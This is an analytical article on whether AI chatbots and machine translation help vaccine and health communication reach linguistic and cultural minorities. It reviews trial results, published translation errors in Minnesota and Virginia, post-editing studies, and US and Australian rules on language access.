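Software was tailoring health advice to people's answers about themselves long before LLMs existed. In 2010, Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi pooled 88 studies of such systems, with 106,243 participants. According to *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*, 56% of women who got tailored messages kept up with mammograms, compared with 50% of those who did not, or one extra woman for every 17 who got the messages. Results did not differ significantly between advice given on paper, by computer or in an automated phone call.

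*A Scoping Review of Tailored Self-management Interventions among Adults* reports that a 2007 meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues also found a small benefit from tailored print materials. The size of the benefit depended partly on what the comparison group received.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Rooke and colleagues measured this for computer programs that help people smoke or drink less. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.22 against a placebo and 0.10 against another real treatment. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease*, which reports these results, rates the quality of the meta-analysis as critically low, but the same pattern appears in the chatbot trials.

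The evidence on cultural adaptation is patchier than the evidence on messages fitted to individuals. *Cultural adaptations to augment health and mental health services*, a systematic review, describes studies that found a benefit in a subgroup but not overall. For instance, a culturally adapted video worked better for women who had adopted less of the majority culture. Two later studies built on this by tailoring the material to how far each person had adopted the majority culture, but in neither did the tailored version work significantly better than the untailored one.

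Subgroup results like these can easily arise by chance. A researcher who checks ten unrelated subgroups for an effect that doesn't exist has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold.

Assumptions about a culture can also lead to a less effective message. *Being targeted* (Yan, 2022) tested face mask appeals based on individualist or collective values among European Americans and Asian Americans. European Americans, whom textbooks usually describe as individualists, responded better to the collective appeal, while Asian Americans responded to both. An LLM told to match each group's supposed values would have given European Americans the weaker message.

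### A chatbot for parents in Shanghai and Anhui

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes almost all cervical cancers, and a vaccine prevents most of them. Most Chinese families have to pay for it. A domestic vaccine costs about $48 a dose. Parents prefer the imported one, which covers nine types of the virus, but it costs $183 and is scarce. By 2022, under 5% of Chinese girls aged 9 to 14 had been vaccinated.

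*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in ten middle schools in a district of Shanghai and in urban and rural parts of Anhui province. The researchers randomly assigned 180 classes, so all parents in a class were in the same group. Parents in half the classes could use the chatbot for two weeks, and coordinators sent them the link every four days. The other parents got "usual care", which was whatever vaccine promotion was already happening locally. The analysis covers 2,671 parents whose daughters had neither received nor booked the vaccine.

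The chatbot used GPT-4 to generate each answer from passages it retrieved from a database. The team built the database from Chinese health authorities' material, and public health experts checked it. Parents could talk to an "expert" persona, which gave detailed answers with references, or a warmer "nurse" persona.

| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
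|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Vaccination booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Either of these | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Asked a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3%, then 70.9% | 72.1%, then 68.1% |
| HPV knowledge out of 10, before and after | 6.3, then 7.1 | 6.1, then 6.2 |

The main result is the gap of 5.3 percentage points in the third row, or one extra girl vaccinated or booked for every 19 parents offered the chatbot. That is a large effect for something so cheap to use. Counting only girls who had the injection, the gap is 1.2 points, or one extra girl for every 81 parents.

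The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but had to rely on parents' reports of bookings. They counted bookings because the wait for the preferred vaccine is often six months or longer. This is reasonable, but families can cancel during the wait, and the trial ended too early to show how many did.

Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and the chatbot made no significant difference to it. Nearly three-quarters of the parents were willing from the start, so the chatbot seems to have raised bookings by getting some willing parents to act rather than by persuading reluctant ones. Its largest effect was to send parents to a health professional, who may have done much of the persuading.

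The reminders may also explain part of the effect. Parents in the chatbot group got a message about HPV every four days and the others did not, so the trial measures the combined effect of the chatbot and the reminders. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that other factors, such as girls in different classes at the same school talking to each other, could have hidden part of the effect.

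Among rural parents, an underserved group, those with the chatbot were 8.81 times as likely to vaccinate or book as those without it, compared with 3.85 times in the whole trial. The 95% confidence interval for the rural ratio is 2.74 to 28.35, which is wide enough to suggest that only about three of the 428 rural parents in the comparison group had vaccinated or booked. One more would have lowered the rural ratio to under 7. The chatbot probably helped rural families, but the data can't show that it helped them more than others.

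Children whose parents had moved away for work made up 5% of the sample. Hou and colleagues could not estimate an effect for them, because none of those in the comparison group had been vaccinated or had a vaccination booked.

Parents who talked to the nurse character vaccinated or booked more often (9.6%) than those who used only the expert (5.2%). Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that simpler, more conversational language works better. But parents chose which character to use, so those who tried the nurse may already have been keener to vaccinate.

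### Three minutes with GPT-4o, or with a government web page

"Usual care" is a weak comparison, because most agencies already have a decent leaflet. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) used a stricter one in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada whose child had not received the HPV vaccine, or may not have. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

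The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group saw nothing, and another read official HPV material from their own country for at least three minutes. The other two spent at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was told to encourage vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, so that its messages were tailored to that parent. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, and the other kept to three conversational sentences at a time.

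The table shows how many points higher each group's intention was than that of the parents who saw nothing:

| Group | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 13.5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 | 3.3 (not significant) | 3.7 (not significant) |
| Chatbot, conversational | 8.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 (not significant) |

The values of Cohen's d in the first column are 0.53, 0.48 and 0.33. They are not directly comparable with Rooke's figures because Sehgal and colleagues divided by about 25 points, the variation left after allowing for each parent's starting point. Dividing by 34 points, the spread of the parents' original answers, would give 0.39, 0.35 and 0.25.

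The government text therefore did at least as well as a chatbot that had information about each parent's concerns. One possible reason is that parents in both groups were mostly reading several hundred words about HPV. The usual-style chatbot wrote 821 words per conversation on average, while parents in the chatbot groups typed 63. The official material was 589 to 680 words long. The conversational chatbot wrote only 373 words and did significantly worse than the official material.

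Poor facts are an unlikely explanation. A clinician checked 50 of the chatbot's more evidence-heavy replies and found all of them accurate and appropriate.

After 45 days, the effects of the official material and both chatbots had shrunk by more than half. The usual-style chatbot only just missed significance against no message (p = 0.053), and neither chatbot differed significantly from the official material. These results support a weaker claim than Sehgal and colleagues' conclusion that the effect of the official material lasted and that of the chatbots did not.

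No group reported significantly more vaccinations, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. By day 45, a total of 82 parents had reported that their child was vaccinated. The odds of vaccination with the usual-style chatbot were 1.72 times those in the group that saw nothing, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 3.31, so the chatbot could have slightly lowered the odds or roughly tripled them. Some busy parents may also need longer than 45 days to get their child to an appointment.

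More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups. About 19% never gave an intention score afterwards, compared with 13% of those assigned the official material and 10% of those assigned no message. Most of the extra dropouts opened the survey but quit before or during the conversation. Sehgal and colleagues filled in the missing scores statistically, which assumes that parents who left would have answered like similar parents who stayed. If the missing parents had gained nothing, the usual-style chatbot's 12 points would shrink to about 10. An agency would have to count dropout as a result too, since a parent who closes the chat learns nothing from it.

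The researchers paid people to read the official material for at least three minutes, and 98% of those who answered said they had read it carefully. Outside a study, few parents give a health department's web page that much attention. A chatbot might keep their attention longer, as parents chose to spend about 70 seconds more with the usual-style version.

About 80% of the participants were white, and most were at least moderately familiar with AI. The trial therefore provides little evidence about parents who can't read the official material. Without a chatbot, these parents may get no information, which makes the comparison with no message more relevant to them than the comparison with the government's text.

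In an earlier US trial by Xu and colleagues, described by Sehgal and colleagues, a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' vaccination intentions more than a CDC brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they reported their intentions in the same session.

### Scripted chatbots in Kenya, Nigeria and Hong Kong

The COVID-19 vaccine chatbot for Kenya and Nigeria, mentioned earlier, gave scripted answers, as one of the researchers says in the Center for Global Development's *The US Just Changed Vaccine Guidance. Can AI Help Families Decide?*. People often cite the chatbot as evidence for AI, but the research group added generative models to its chatbot platform only after a grant renewal in 2023, according to the University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments*.

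The trial was adaptive, meaning that early results influenced what later participants saw. The researchers first wrote several replies to each common worry about the vaccine and tested them on users to find which worked best for each worry. They then compared the improved chatbot with one that delivered general pro-vaccine messages in the style of a public service announcement.

Both groups used a chatbot and read arguments for vaccination, which makes this a demanding comparison. The main difference was whether the text addressed the person's own concern. Addressing it raised intention and willingness to be vaccinated by 4–5%, allAfrica reports, with the largest effect among the people who had been most hesitant. More than 22,000 people used the chatbot, but the researchers did not check whether they went on to get vaccinated.

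The tailoring was based on the experiment and on focus groups that the researchers held in both countries before launch to learn what worried people. A generative chatbot could use the same knowledge, but this trial doesn't show whether it would use it well.

Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, studied adults of Pakistani, Indian and Nepali origin in Hong Kong, a group that agencies often fail to reach. Their chatbot was also scripted. It ran in a phone app in English, Urdu and Nepali, could read its text aloud, and sent messages and reminders twice a week for four weeks. It explained how to book a vaccination, and users could contact a research assistant of their own ethnicity.

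Three months after the programme ended, 68.0% of the chatbot group had received a flu vaccine, compared with 2.0% of a group still waiting for the app. The researchers had planned for a rise from 15% to 30%. The difference between the groups is far larger than any other result in this section.

The results call for caution because Wong and colleagues randomly assigned six community centres, not 612 individuals. Suppose that three centres were going to have high vaccination rates anyway, perhaps because a mobile clinic was due to visit them. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three, so there would be a 1 in 20 chance of all three being assigned to the chatbot group. A trial with six centres can't rule out this kind of imbalance. The very small p-value that the study reports (below 0.001) therefore depends heavily on its statistical model.

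The comparison group got no vaccine messages, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the language, the reminders, the booking advice or the chatbot itself. Human helpers probably contributed little, since they received only 18 questions.

The same chatbot also covered COVID-19 vaccination for the same participants, but it had almost no effect on uptake. Seven people in the chatbot group had a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with two in the other group. By then the sense of emergency had passed, and Hong Kong recommended boosters only for priority groups, which did not include most of the chatbot's users. Providing the chatbot in the right language was not enough to create demand for the vaccine under those conditions.

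The cultural adaptation was fairly light. The team kept the English term "COVID-19" in the Urdu text because Urdu speakers rarely use an Urdu one. After nine testers asked for an image that reflected their community, the team added a blue colour scheme and a picture of a temple to the app. About 40% of the several hundred participants were Muslim. The picture evidently did no great harm, but the team had chosen it for all of them based on feedback from only nine people.

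Other scripted chatbots have had mixed results. The Communication Initiative reports that in France, 145 of 338 people had positive attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines before using a chatbot with 51 stored questions and answers, and 199 did afterwards. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* covers trials in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore, where people could ask questions in Thai, Chinese or English, depending on the place. The Thai trial used a chatbot that the health ministry had helped to develop. The Vaccine Confidence Project's *Evaluating the effectiveness of multilingual COVID-19 vaccine chatbots* describes the findings as mixed, depending on the population, so offering several languages does not guarantee an effect.

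### Why the trials disagree

The results look contradictory mainly because the trials asked different things:

| Trial | How the chatbot answered | What the comparison group got | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Generative | Usual local promotion | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Generative | Nothing | Intention 12.1 points higher at first |
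| Sehgal and colleagues | Generative | Government material | Intention 1.4 points lower at first (not significant) |
| Kenya and Nigeria | Scripted | A chatbot with general messages | Intention 4–5% higher |
| Wong and colleagues | Scripted | Usual community services | 68.0% had a flu vaccine, against 2.0% |

The second and third rows describe the same chatbot, used by the same parents on the same day. It did better than no information and about as well as an official web page. If Sehgal and colleagues had left out the group that read the official material, they would have reported a clear success for AI. An agency reading about any trial should therefore check whether the comparison group received something like the agency's current leaflet. If it didn't, a positive result shows only that telling people about a vaccine is better than not telling them.

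Conversation length does not explain the gap between the two generative trials. Parents in China had the chatbot for two weeks but typically logged in once, and a typical session lasted 2.9 minutes, about the same as the three minutes Sehgal and colleagues required. The Chinese parents did, however, have reminders and could open the chatbot when a question occurred to them. Wong's participants had far more exposure, with an average of nine logins of about eight minutes each.

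A better explanation is that the parents faced different obstacles. Most of the Chinese parents were willing to vaccinate but had not got around to it, whereas the parents in the online trial mostly did not intend to. It is easier to help someone book than to change their mind. Brown, Barrera and colleagues, in *A Behaviourally Informed Chatbot Increases Vaccination Rates in Argentina*, found that a two-way WhatsApp chatbot raised COVID-19 vaccination more than a one-way reminder did. Wong and colleagues, who cite this trial of 249,705 people, say that the chatbot was meant to make getting vaccinated simpler, not to argue with doubters, and that it more than tripled uptake compared with the control group. The trial is also the best evidence here that a chatbot can be more effective than a reminder alone.

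The Kenyan and Nigerian result is a partial exception, because the most hesitant people there changed the most. But the change was in their stated intentions, and they also had the most room to increase. Sehgal and colleagues describe a similar split in a trial on bowel cancer, where an LLM chatbot made people more willing to do an at-home stool test but not to have a colonoscopy.

A trial's result can depend on whether it measures intentions or behaviour. Intentions rose in the online trial without a detectable rise in vaccination. In China, bookings rose but willingness did not, so a survey of willingness alone would have missed the chatbot's effect. The PROMPTS trial in Kenya also measured behaviour, but it did not test a generative chatbot.

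Setting probably explains some of the remaining difference between the trials' results. Hou and colleagues warn that their result may not apply where the HPV vaccine is free and schools give it routinely. In such places, most parents who only needed encouragement have already had it, and those whose children are still unvaccinated may be more like the parents in the online trial.

### The trial nobody has run

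Several experiments come close to testing cultural adaptation by AI. *Lessons learned from the “Goodie Box”* describes a field experiment with Jamaican women who had not had a smear test for at least three years. Some got an HPV self-test kit with messages written for Jamaican culture, and others got the kit without messages. Any difference between the groups could come from the messages' cultural content or from getting messages at all. Lu (2025), in *Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction*, compared targeted AI messages with good generic ones among 1,435 US adults, but the messages targeted extraversion and pseudoscientific beliefs instead of culture.

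There is still no trial that gives everyone the same AI-written advice in their own language and varies only the cultural adaptation. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) used this kind of control to study chatbots. It gave both groups the same questions and answers, but let only one group choose which to read.

In a trial among Somali parents in Minnesota, one group might get a plain Somali translation of the measles notice. A second group would get a Somali version with the same facts and length that AI had adapted more deeply to the culture, for example by adding a father's story about autism. Both messages would come from the same clinic, with the same number of reminders, and the researchers would check the children's vaccination records six months later. A third group could get a version written by Somali health workers,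 to test whether the AI's adaptation is as good as theirs. The trial would also help settle whether a message should mention autism at all.

In a trial among Somali speakers who can't read English, both groups should receive messages in Somali, because comparing Somali messages with English ones would reveal little. The trial would then measure the effect of deeper cultural adaptation, such as fitting the message to readers' beliefs and values, which LLMs have not yet been shown to do.

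The difficulty is size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, each group needs roughly this many parents:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who vaccinate in the two groups. If 10% of parents vaccinate after the plain version, the numbers are:

| Vaccinate after the adapted version | Parents needed in each group |
|---|---|
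| 18% | 290 |
| 15% | 680 |
| 12.4% | 2,700 |

A trial that randomly assigns clinics instead of parents needs more, since families at the same clinic tend to behave alike.

The first and last rows could describe the same message. If adaptation adds 8 points among the 30% of parents who mostly use Somali in daily life and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 2.4 points. A trial open to all Somali parents would then need about 5,400 participants, while a trial restricted to the first group would need fewer than 600. In some studies adaptation helped only some people, which is a reason to decide before a trial who is likely to benefit and to recruit them. People within a community also differ in ways other than culture. *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* (2026), which concerns Somali American adolescents, argues for fitting messages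 to both age and culture.

According to Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, the University of Pennsylvania team that ran the online HPV trial is now studying AI-supported vaccine communication in Nigeria and wants to learn how to adapt chatbots to local conditions. The team could run the first trial of this kind if it gives one group an unadapted version of the same chatbot.

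## Published errors, human review and legal rules

Researchers usually check the messages they test, but agencies sometimes publish translations that no one fluent in the language has checked, and readers find the mistakes. The usual remedy is to have a qualified translator review the text before publication. US health rules require this review for machine translations of critical text. Review works well for written notices in languages with enough translators, less well in languages with few speakers, and hardly at all for live chat.

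### Insurance "with holes" in Minnesota

On 5 February 2024, the Minnesota Department of Human Services reminded people on state health insurance to keep their contact details up to date or risk a gap in coverage. It posted the reminder on Facebook in English, Hmong, Somali, Vietnamese, Russian and Spanish. The department runs insurance and welfare programmes and is separate from the Minnesota Department of Health, which publishes the measles poster.

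Bee Vang-Moua, who directs the Hmong language programme at the University of Minnesota, found parts of sentences missing from the Hmong version and the rest translated so literally that no Hmong elder would understand it. She complained to the department and, on 20 February, on Facebook. Sahan Journal then had native speakers and its own staff check the other four translations. The Vietnamese, Russian and Spanish versions were essentially accurate. In the Somali version, the main line, about not risking a gap in your health insurance, became "Do not endanger your medical insurance with holes."

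The department replaced the Hmong post with a note admitting "significant errors" and later published a corrected version. The Somali text was still up when the article came out, because the department could not find a Somali speaker on its staff to fix it. The department dealt with the Hmong text first because more people had complained about it.

Some people suspected Google Translate, which the department denies using. The translation came from LATN Language Solutions, an Atlanta company that did not answer the newspaper's questions, so it is unclear whether software was involved. The department had stopped using LATN as its main translator for public texts in April 2023, after criticism from employees and community members, but later mistakenly reposted one of its old translations. The case is good evidence of weak checking but can't be counted as an AI error.

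### "Not necessary" in Virginia

In January 2021, a Virginia Department of Health web page of common questions about the COVID-19 vaccine said that "the vaccine is not required". Google Translate turned this into "la vacuna no es necesaria", or "the vaccine is not necessary". The Richmond television station WRIC reported that a member of the state's vaccination advisory group raised concerns and that the Virginian-Pilot newspaper broke the story. Graham, in *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*, reports that the wording had been online for nearly a month.

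The department stood by the translation. Its communications director, Maria Reppas, told WRIC that many Spanish speakers understood the sentence as intended, to mean that nobody would force them to get the vaccine. That reading is reasonable, because *necesaria* can mean either "required" or "needed". The ambiguity also makes the error hard to catch, since the sentence is grammatical and each word is a defensible translation.

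The page later carried a longer Spanish answer, which said the vaccine would not be mandatory and recommended getting it. The English sentence, at least as WRIC quotes it, contained no recommendation, so part of the problem was in the original English.

Bell reports in *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* that Latinos accounted for 21% of Virginia's COVID-19 hospitalisations at the time but only 9% of people receiving a dose. Nothing shows that the sentence contributed to this gap, but the timing was very bad. For its most important COVID-19 texts, the department relied on Google Translate and three marketing agencies that did not list translation among their services. A month after the first story, a journalist found that the state's new vaccine registration site also used Google Translate for Spanish, Graham reports in *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19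 page again*.

### Why such cases give no error rate

The Virginia department offered its website in more than 90 languages through Google Translate. The error that made the news was in Spanish, which has by far the most readers in Virginia of those languages. An equally bad sentence in Tigrinya might have gone unnoticed, because an error reaches a newspaper only if someone reads the text, realises that it is wrong and complains to the right person. The Minnesota department had posted its Hmong translation four times since December 2022, and says it heard no complaint until the fourth.

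A made-up example shows how misleading a count of published errors can be:

| | Widely read language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Pages translated | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share seriously wrong | 2% | 40% |
| Pages seriously wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that a wrong page makes the news | 25% | 5% |
| Errors in the news | 5 | 2 |

The small language has 20 times the error rate but fewer than half as many news stories. Local circumstances also affect the number of stories. Vang-Moua gives students extra credit for reporting bad Hmong translations, so a mistake in St. Paul is probably more likely to be reported than the same mistake in another state.

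Sahan Journal came closest to an audit when it checked one post and found problems in two of the five languages. But the newspaper chose that post because people had complained about it. To learn its error rate, an agency would have to pick translated pages at random and pay people to read them.

### Correcting a machine's draft

Post-editing, in which people correct machine translations, is much older than ChatGPT. When public health staff in Seattle and King County, Washington, had documents translated by people, each took between 17 hours and six days and cost $130 to $1,220. Editing the human translations proceeded at roughly 2 to 6 words a minute, compared with 10 to 30 for machine translation with post-editing. Bilingual public health professionals who compared the results without knowing which was which liked both kinds equally. However, the timing covered only three documents, and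 the machine translations were free apart from the wages of the people who corrected them.

A later test in Chinese had the opposite result. In *Machine Translation of Public Health Materials From English to Chinese*, raters who did not know how each translation was produced consistently chose the human translations over Google Translate output corrected by native speakers with health backgrounds. Professional translators might have corrected it better. The most common machine error was choosing the wrong sense of a word (40%), as also happened in Virginia. *The Use of Machine Translation for Outreach and Health Communication*, a 2023 review, concluded that tools such as Google Translate and DeepL are good enough for public health if post-editing is mandatory.

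The most useful recent evidence comes from the six-language study by Brewster and colleagues, cited earlier for its results on unedited ChatGPT-4o translations. Professional linguists also corrected ChatGPT's drafts, while other linguists translated the same 20 hospital texts from scratch. In Armenian, the corrected drafts scored 3.9 out of 5 for overall quality, far higher than the unedited drafts and slightly higher than the professional translations (3.6). Corrected drafts also scored higher than professional translations in Bengali and Spanish, and about the same in Arabic, Chinese and Somali. Overall, raters preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

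Correcting was also faster in every language, although the difference in Armenian was not significant:

| Language | Minutes to correct a draft | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Average | 7.1 | 16.8 |

ChatGPT's Somali drafts were among the worst, yet correcting them took less than half as long as correcting the Spanish ones, which were among the best. The corrected Somali texts scored below the professional translations for accuracy and fluency, and raters slightly preferred the professional versions (42.5% against 38.3%). Whoever corrected the Somali drafts may have left too many errors in. The study doesn't establish whether this happened, but an agency that judges post-editing by time saved would reward that kind of review.

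Brewster and colleagues did not measure cost. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a report for the California Health Care Foundation, puts professional translation at about $0.10 to $0.30 a word. A 500-word notice in six languages would therefore cost about $300 to $900. Companies that sell AI-assisted translation claim savings of 50–70%, which would reduce the cost to between $90 and $450. The minutes in the table also exclude administration and time spent in a queue, and during an outbreak the wait may matter more than the cost.

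Children's Hospital Los Angeles has saved even more time. Its interpreters used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for one discharge, and now spend 5 to 10 minutes correcting AI drafts. Jaide Health, which supplies the software, evaluated the Spanish drafts and found more than 99% "medically acceptable". Even if that figure is right, someone who has approved a hundred good drafts in a row may only skim the next one.

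### Languages with too few translators

Many languages have hardly any qualified reviewers. If Virginia had wanted people to correct one 500-word page in 90 languages, it would first have had to find someone qualified in each language. At 10 words a minute, the reviewers would have needed 75 hours in total, and they would have had to repeat the work whenever the advice changed.

Contra Costa Health, a county health system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages, including Khmu and Mayan languages. Staff told Haynes that some patients had arrived in the emergency and maternity departments speaking languages that neither the interpreters nor an outside telephone service could cover. During the pandemic, a shortage of linguists pushed many health institutions towards tools like Google Translate, according to Public Health Post's *Vaccinations Lost in Translation*.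 Human reviewers are therefore often scarcest for the languages in which AI output most needs checking.

Lee Pao Xiong, who directs the Center for Hmong Studies at Concordia University in St. Paul, suspects that many bad Hmong translations come from younger speakers who win contracts but lack the vocabulary for complex subjects. Xiong regularly reviews Hmong translations from around the country and often has to tell the senders to start again.

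### Accurate wording that still fails

A reviewer who compares a translation with the original line by line can miss a problem that a reader would notice at once. In Virginia, a fluent reviewer could have approved "no es necesaria" because the phrase can mean what the English meant. A better test would have been to ask several Spanish speakers to read the page and then say whether they thought they should get the vaccine.

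Dialect causes a similar problem. Public institutions usually translate into White Hmong, Xiong told Sahan Journal, but many Minnesotans speak Green Hmong. Most of them can read White Hmong, although some elders can't. A reviewer could approve a flawless White Hmong text without realising that some of its audience couldn't read it.

After the Facebook episode, the Minnesota department pointed to its newer translation company, Latitude Prime, which uses community review. A community member who is fluent in both languages and knows the subject checks whether the text suits the local dialect and culture. This addresses the right problem, but neither the department nor the company gives figures on how many errors the review catches. One reviewer also can't represent a whole community, and neither could the nine people who tested the Hong Kong vaccine app.

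Asian Health Services in Oakland serves patients in 14 languages. Its existing multilingual staff, who do outreach as well as translation, review everything its AI tools translate. Using AI has made documents much quicker to produce, but the organisation still considers its community health workers essential for judging cultural nuance. It does not use AI for interpreting.

### Live chat, which nobody reads first

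Haynes points out that live interpreting leaves no time for human review or correction. The same is true of a generative chatbot. Lopez Vera (2026) argues in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* that a human interpreter who is unsure can stop and ask, whereas AI output sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. The article is a viewpoint with no new data, but the problem is real for anyone who can't read both languages.

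Some services have people review only the riskiest messages, as PROMPTS does with its nurses. Opalite Health, which sells AI interpreting, sorts conversations into low, medium and high risk and flags the upper two for human review. Staff can also correct translations during the conversation. Both systems depend on software to recognise the risk, and software that handles a language badly may also miss an emergency described in it.

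### What US rules require

About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). Two laws protect their access to health programmes that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on national origin, which regulators have long interpreted to include discrimination based on language. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies similar protection specifically to health programmes.

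The regulations under Section 1557 have dealt explicitly with machine translation since 2024, after both the Virginia error and the Minnesota post. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations, set out in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*:

- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
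- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A quarantine notice or a vaccination schedule would clearly seem to count as "critical" text. A website button that translates every page into 90 languages without human review is hard to reconcile with this rule. But the regulations do not define "critical", and Deeana Jang, a civil rights lawyer whom Haynes interviewed, said that this leaves each organisation to decide which texts qualify. The deadline for review is also vague. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) expects it "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. In an emergency, an agency might take that as permission to publish a translation before checking it.

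The requirement for human review also may not apply to generative chatbots, because it covers machine translation, and a chatbot that composes an answer in Somali may not be translating anything. The same regulations require language assistance to be accurate and timely, and that requirement probably still applies to such a chatbot.

The rule also does not require the reviewer to belong to the community or know how a message will sound to its members. A qualified translator could satisfy the rule and still approve the Virginia sentence.

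### The 2025 order and what followed

On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the country's official language. It also revoked a 2000 order on improving access for people with limited English, according to Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*. In April, the Department of Justice withdrew its 2002 guidance on such access. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, that guidance asked organisations to weigh how many people with limited English they served, how often they served them, how important the service was, and what resources they had. Without it, a health department has less to go on when deciding whether, for example, 300 Somali families justify a translation.

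The Attorney General followed up with a memo to all federal agencies on 14 July 2025, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). It encourages agencies to decide which services would work better in English alone and to use AI where they still need translations, according to Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The department had previously "strongly discouraged" automated translation, according to Public Health Post.

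The department promised new guidance within 180 days, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. That made the deadline 10 January 2026. The department also took down lep.gov, the federal website on language access, until the guidance was ready. The Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page still carried a notice of this in March 2026.

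None of this repealed the laws, as NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025) argues. NILC is an immigrants' rights group with an obvious side in the dispute, but the regulations support its argument. The requirement for human review was still in force on 20 July 2026. The July 2025 memo is addressed to federal agencies, so a state health department can't use it to justify dropping its Somali translations.

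A final rule that HHS issued in October 2026 may matter more. It removes "disparate impact" from the department's Title VI regulations, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Before the change, both the Title VI and Section 1557 regulations covered unintentional discrimination, as the National Health Law Program explained in a guide updated in December 2025. Bad translations are usually unintentional, so they become harder to challenge under Title VI. The human-review requirement is in the Section 1557 regulations, but it may have less force if people have fewer ways to enforce it.

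California law requires state agencies to provide bilingual staff and translated materials once 5% of the people they serve speak a particular language. This helps Spanish speakers throughout the state, but almost no area has enough Khmu speakers to reach the threshold.

### WHO's advice and Healthdirect's switch

WHO's January 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include the generative models behind chatbots, is not binding. Much of it concerns what happens after a system is released. It recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models and publish the results by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. Audits suit live chat better than a rule about reviewing translations, because they can cover conversations that nobody could have read beforehand. WHO released S.A.R.A.H. less than three months after the guidance, and its page about the project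 includes no such breakdown.

Healthdirect Australia, the government-funded service that runs the country's health advice line and website, also relies on checks after publication. It uses Google Translate for some of its web content, according to its *How we use AI* (2026). Readers see a warning that translations may contain errors and are no substitute for professional advice. Every translated page includes a request for feedback, staff carry out "targeted reviews", and Healthdirect can switch off faulty translations. These provisions first appeared in its published statement on 1 July 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Healthdirect Australia* (2026).

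Healthdirect promises that people will review every AI-generated image before use. It makes no such promise for translated text, even though a wrong dose in a translation can do more harm than a flawed image.

This approach lets agencies publish far more pages in far more languages than translators could review, and a parent who reads only Tigrinya may prefer a flawed page to none. But it relies on readers to find the errors. If one reader in 200 leaves feedback, a Spanish page with 10,000 readers gets about 50 comments, and a Tigrinya page with 100 readers probably gets none.

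The feedback form also asks whether the translation is clear and easy to understand. That question would have caught the Somali insurance "with holes" but not "la vacuna no es necesaria", which is clear but wrong. A reader who can't read the English has no way of knowing about that error. Healthdirect does not publish how many translations it has reviewed or switched off, so outsiders can't tell how well the system works.

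Healthdirect also offers multilingual material produced with the Federation of Ethnic Communities' Councils of Australia (Healthdirect Australia, *Multi-language health resources*). An agency with few translators could divide its work in a similar way. People would translate and test the instructions that could hurt someone if they were wrong, such as doses, isolation periods and when to call an ambulance. The agency would machine-translate the rest and add a warning.
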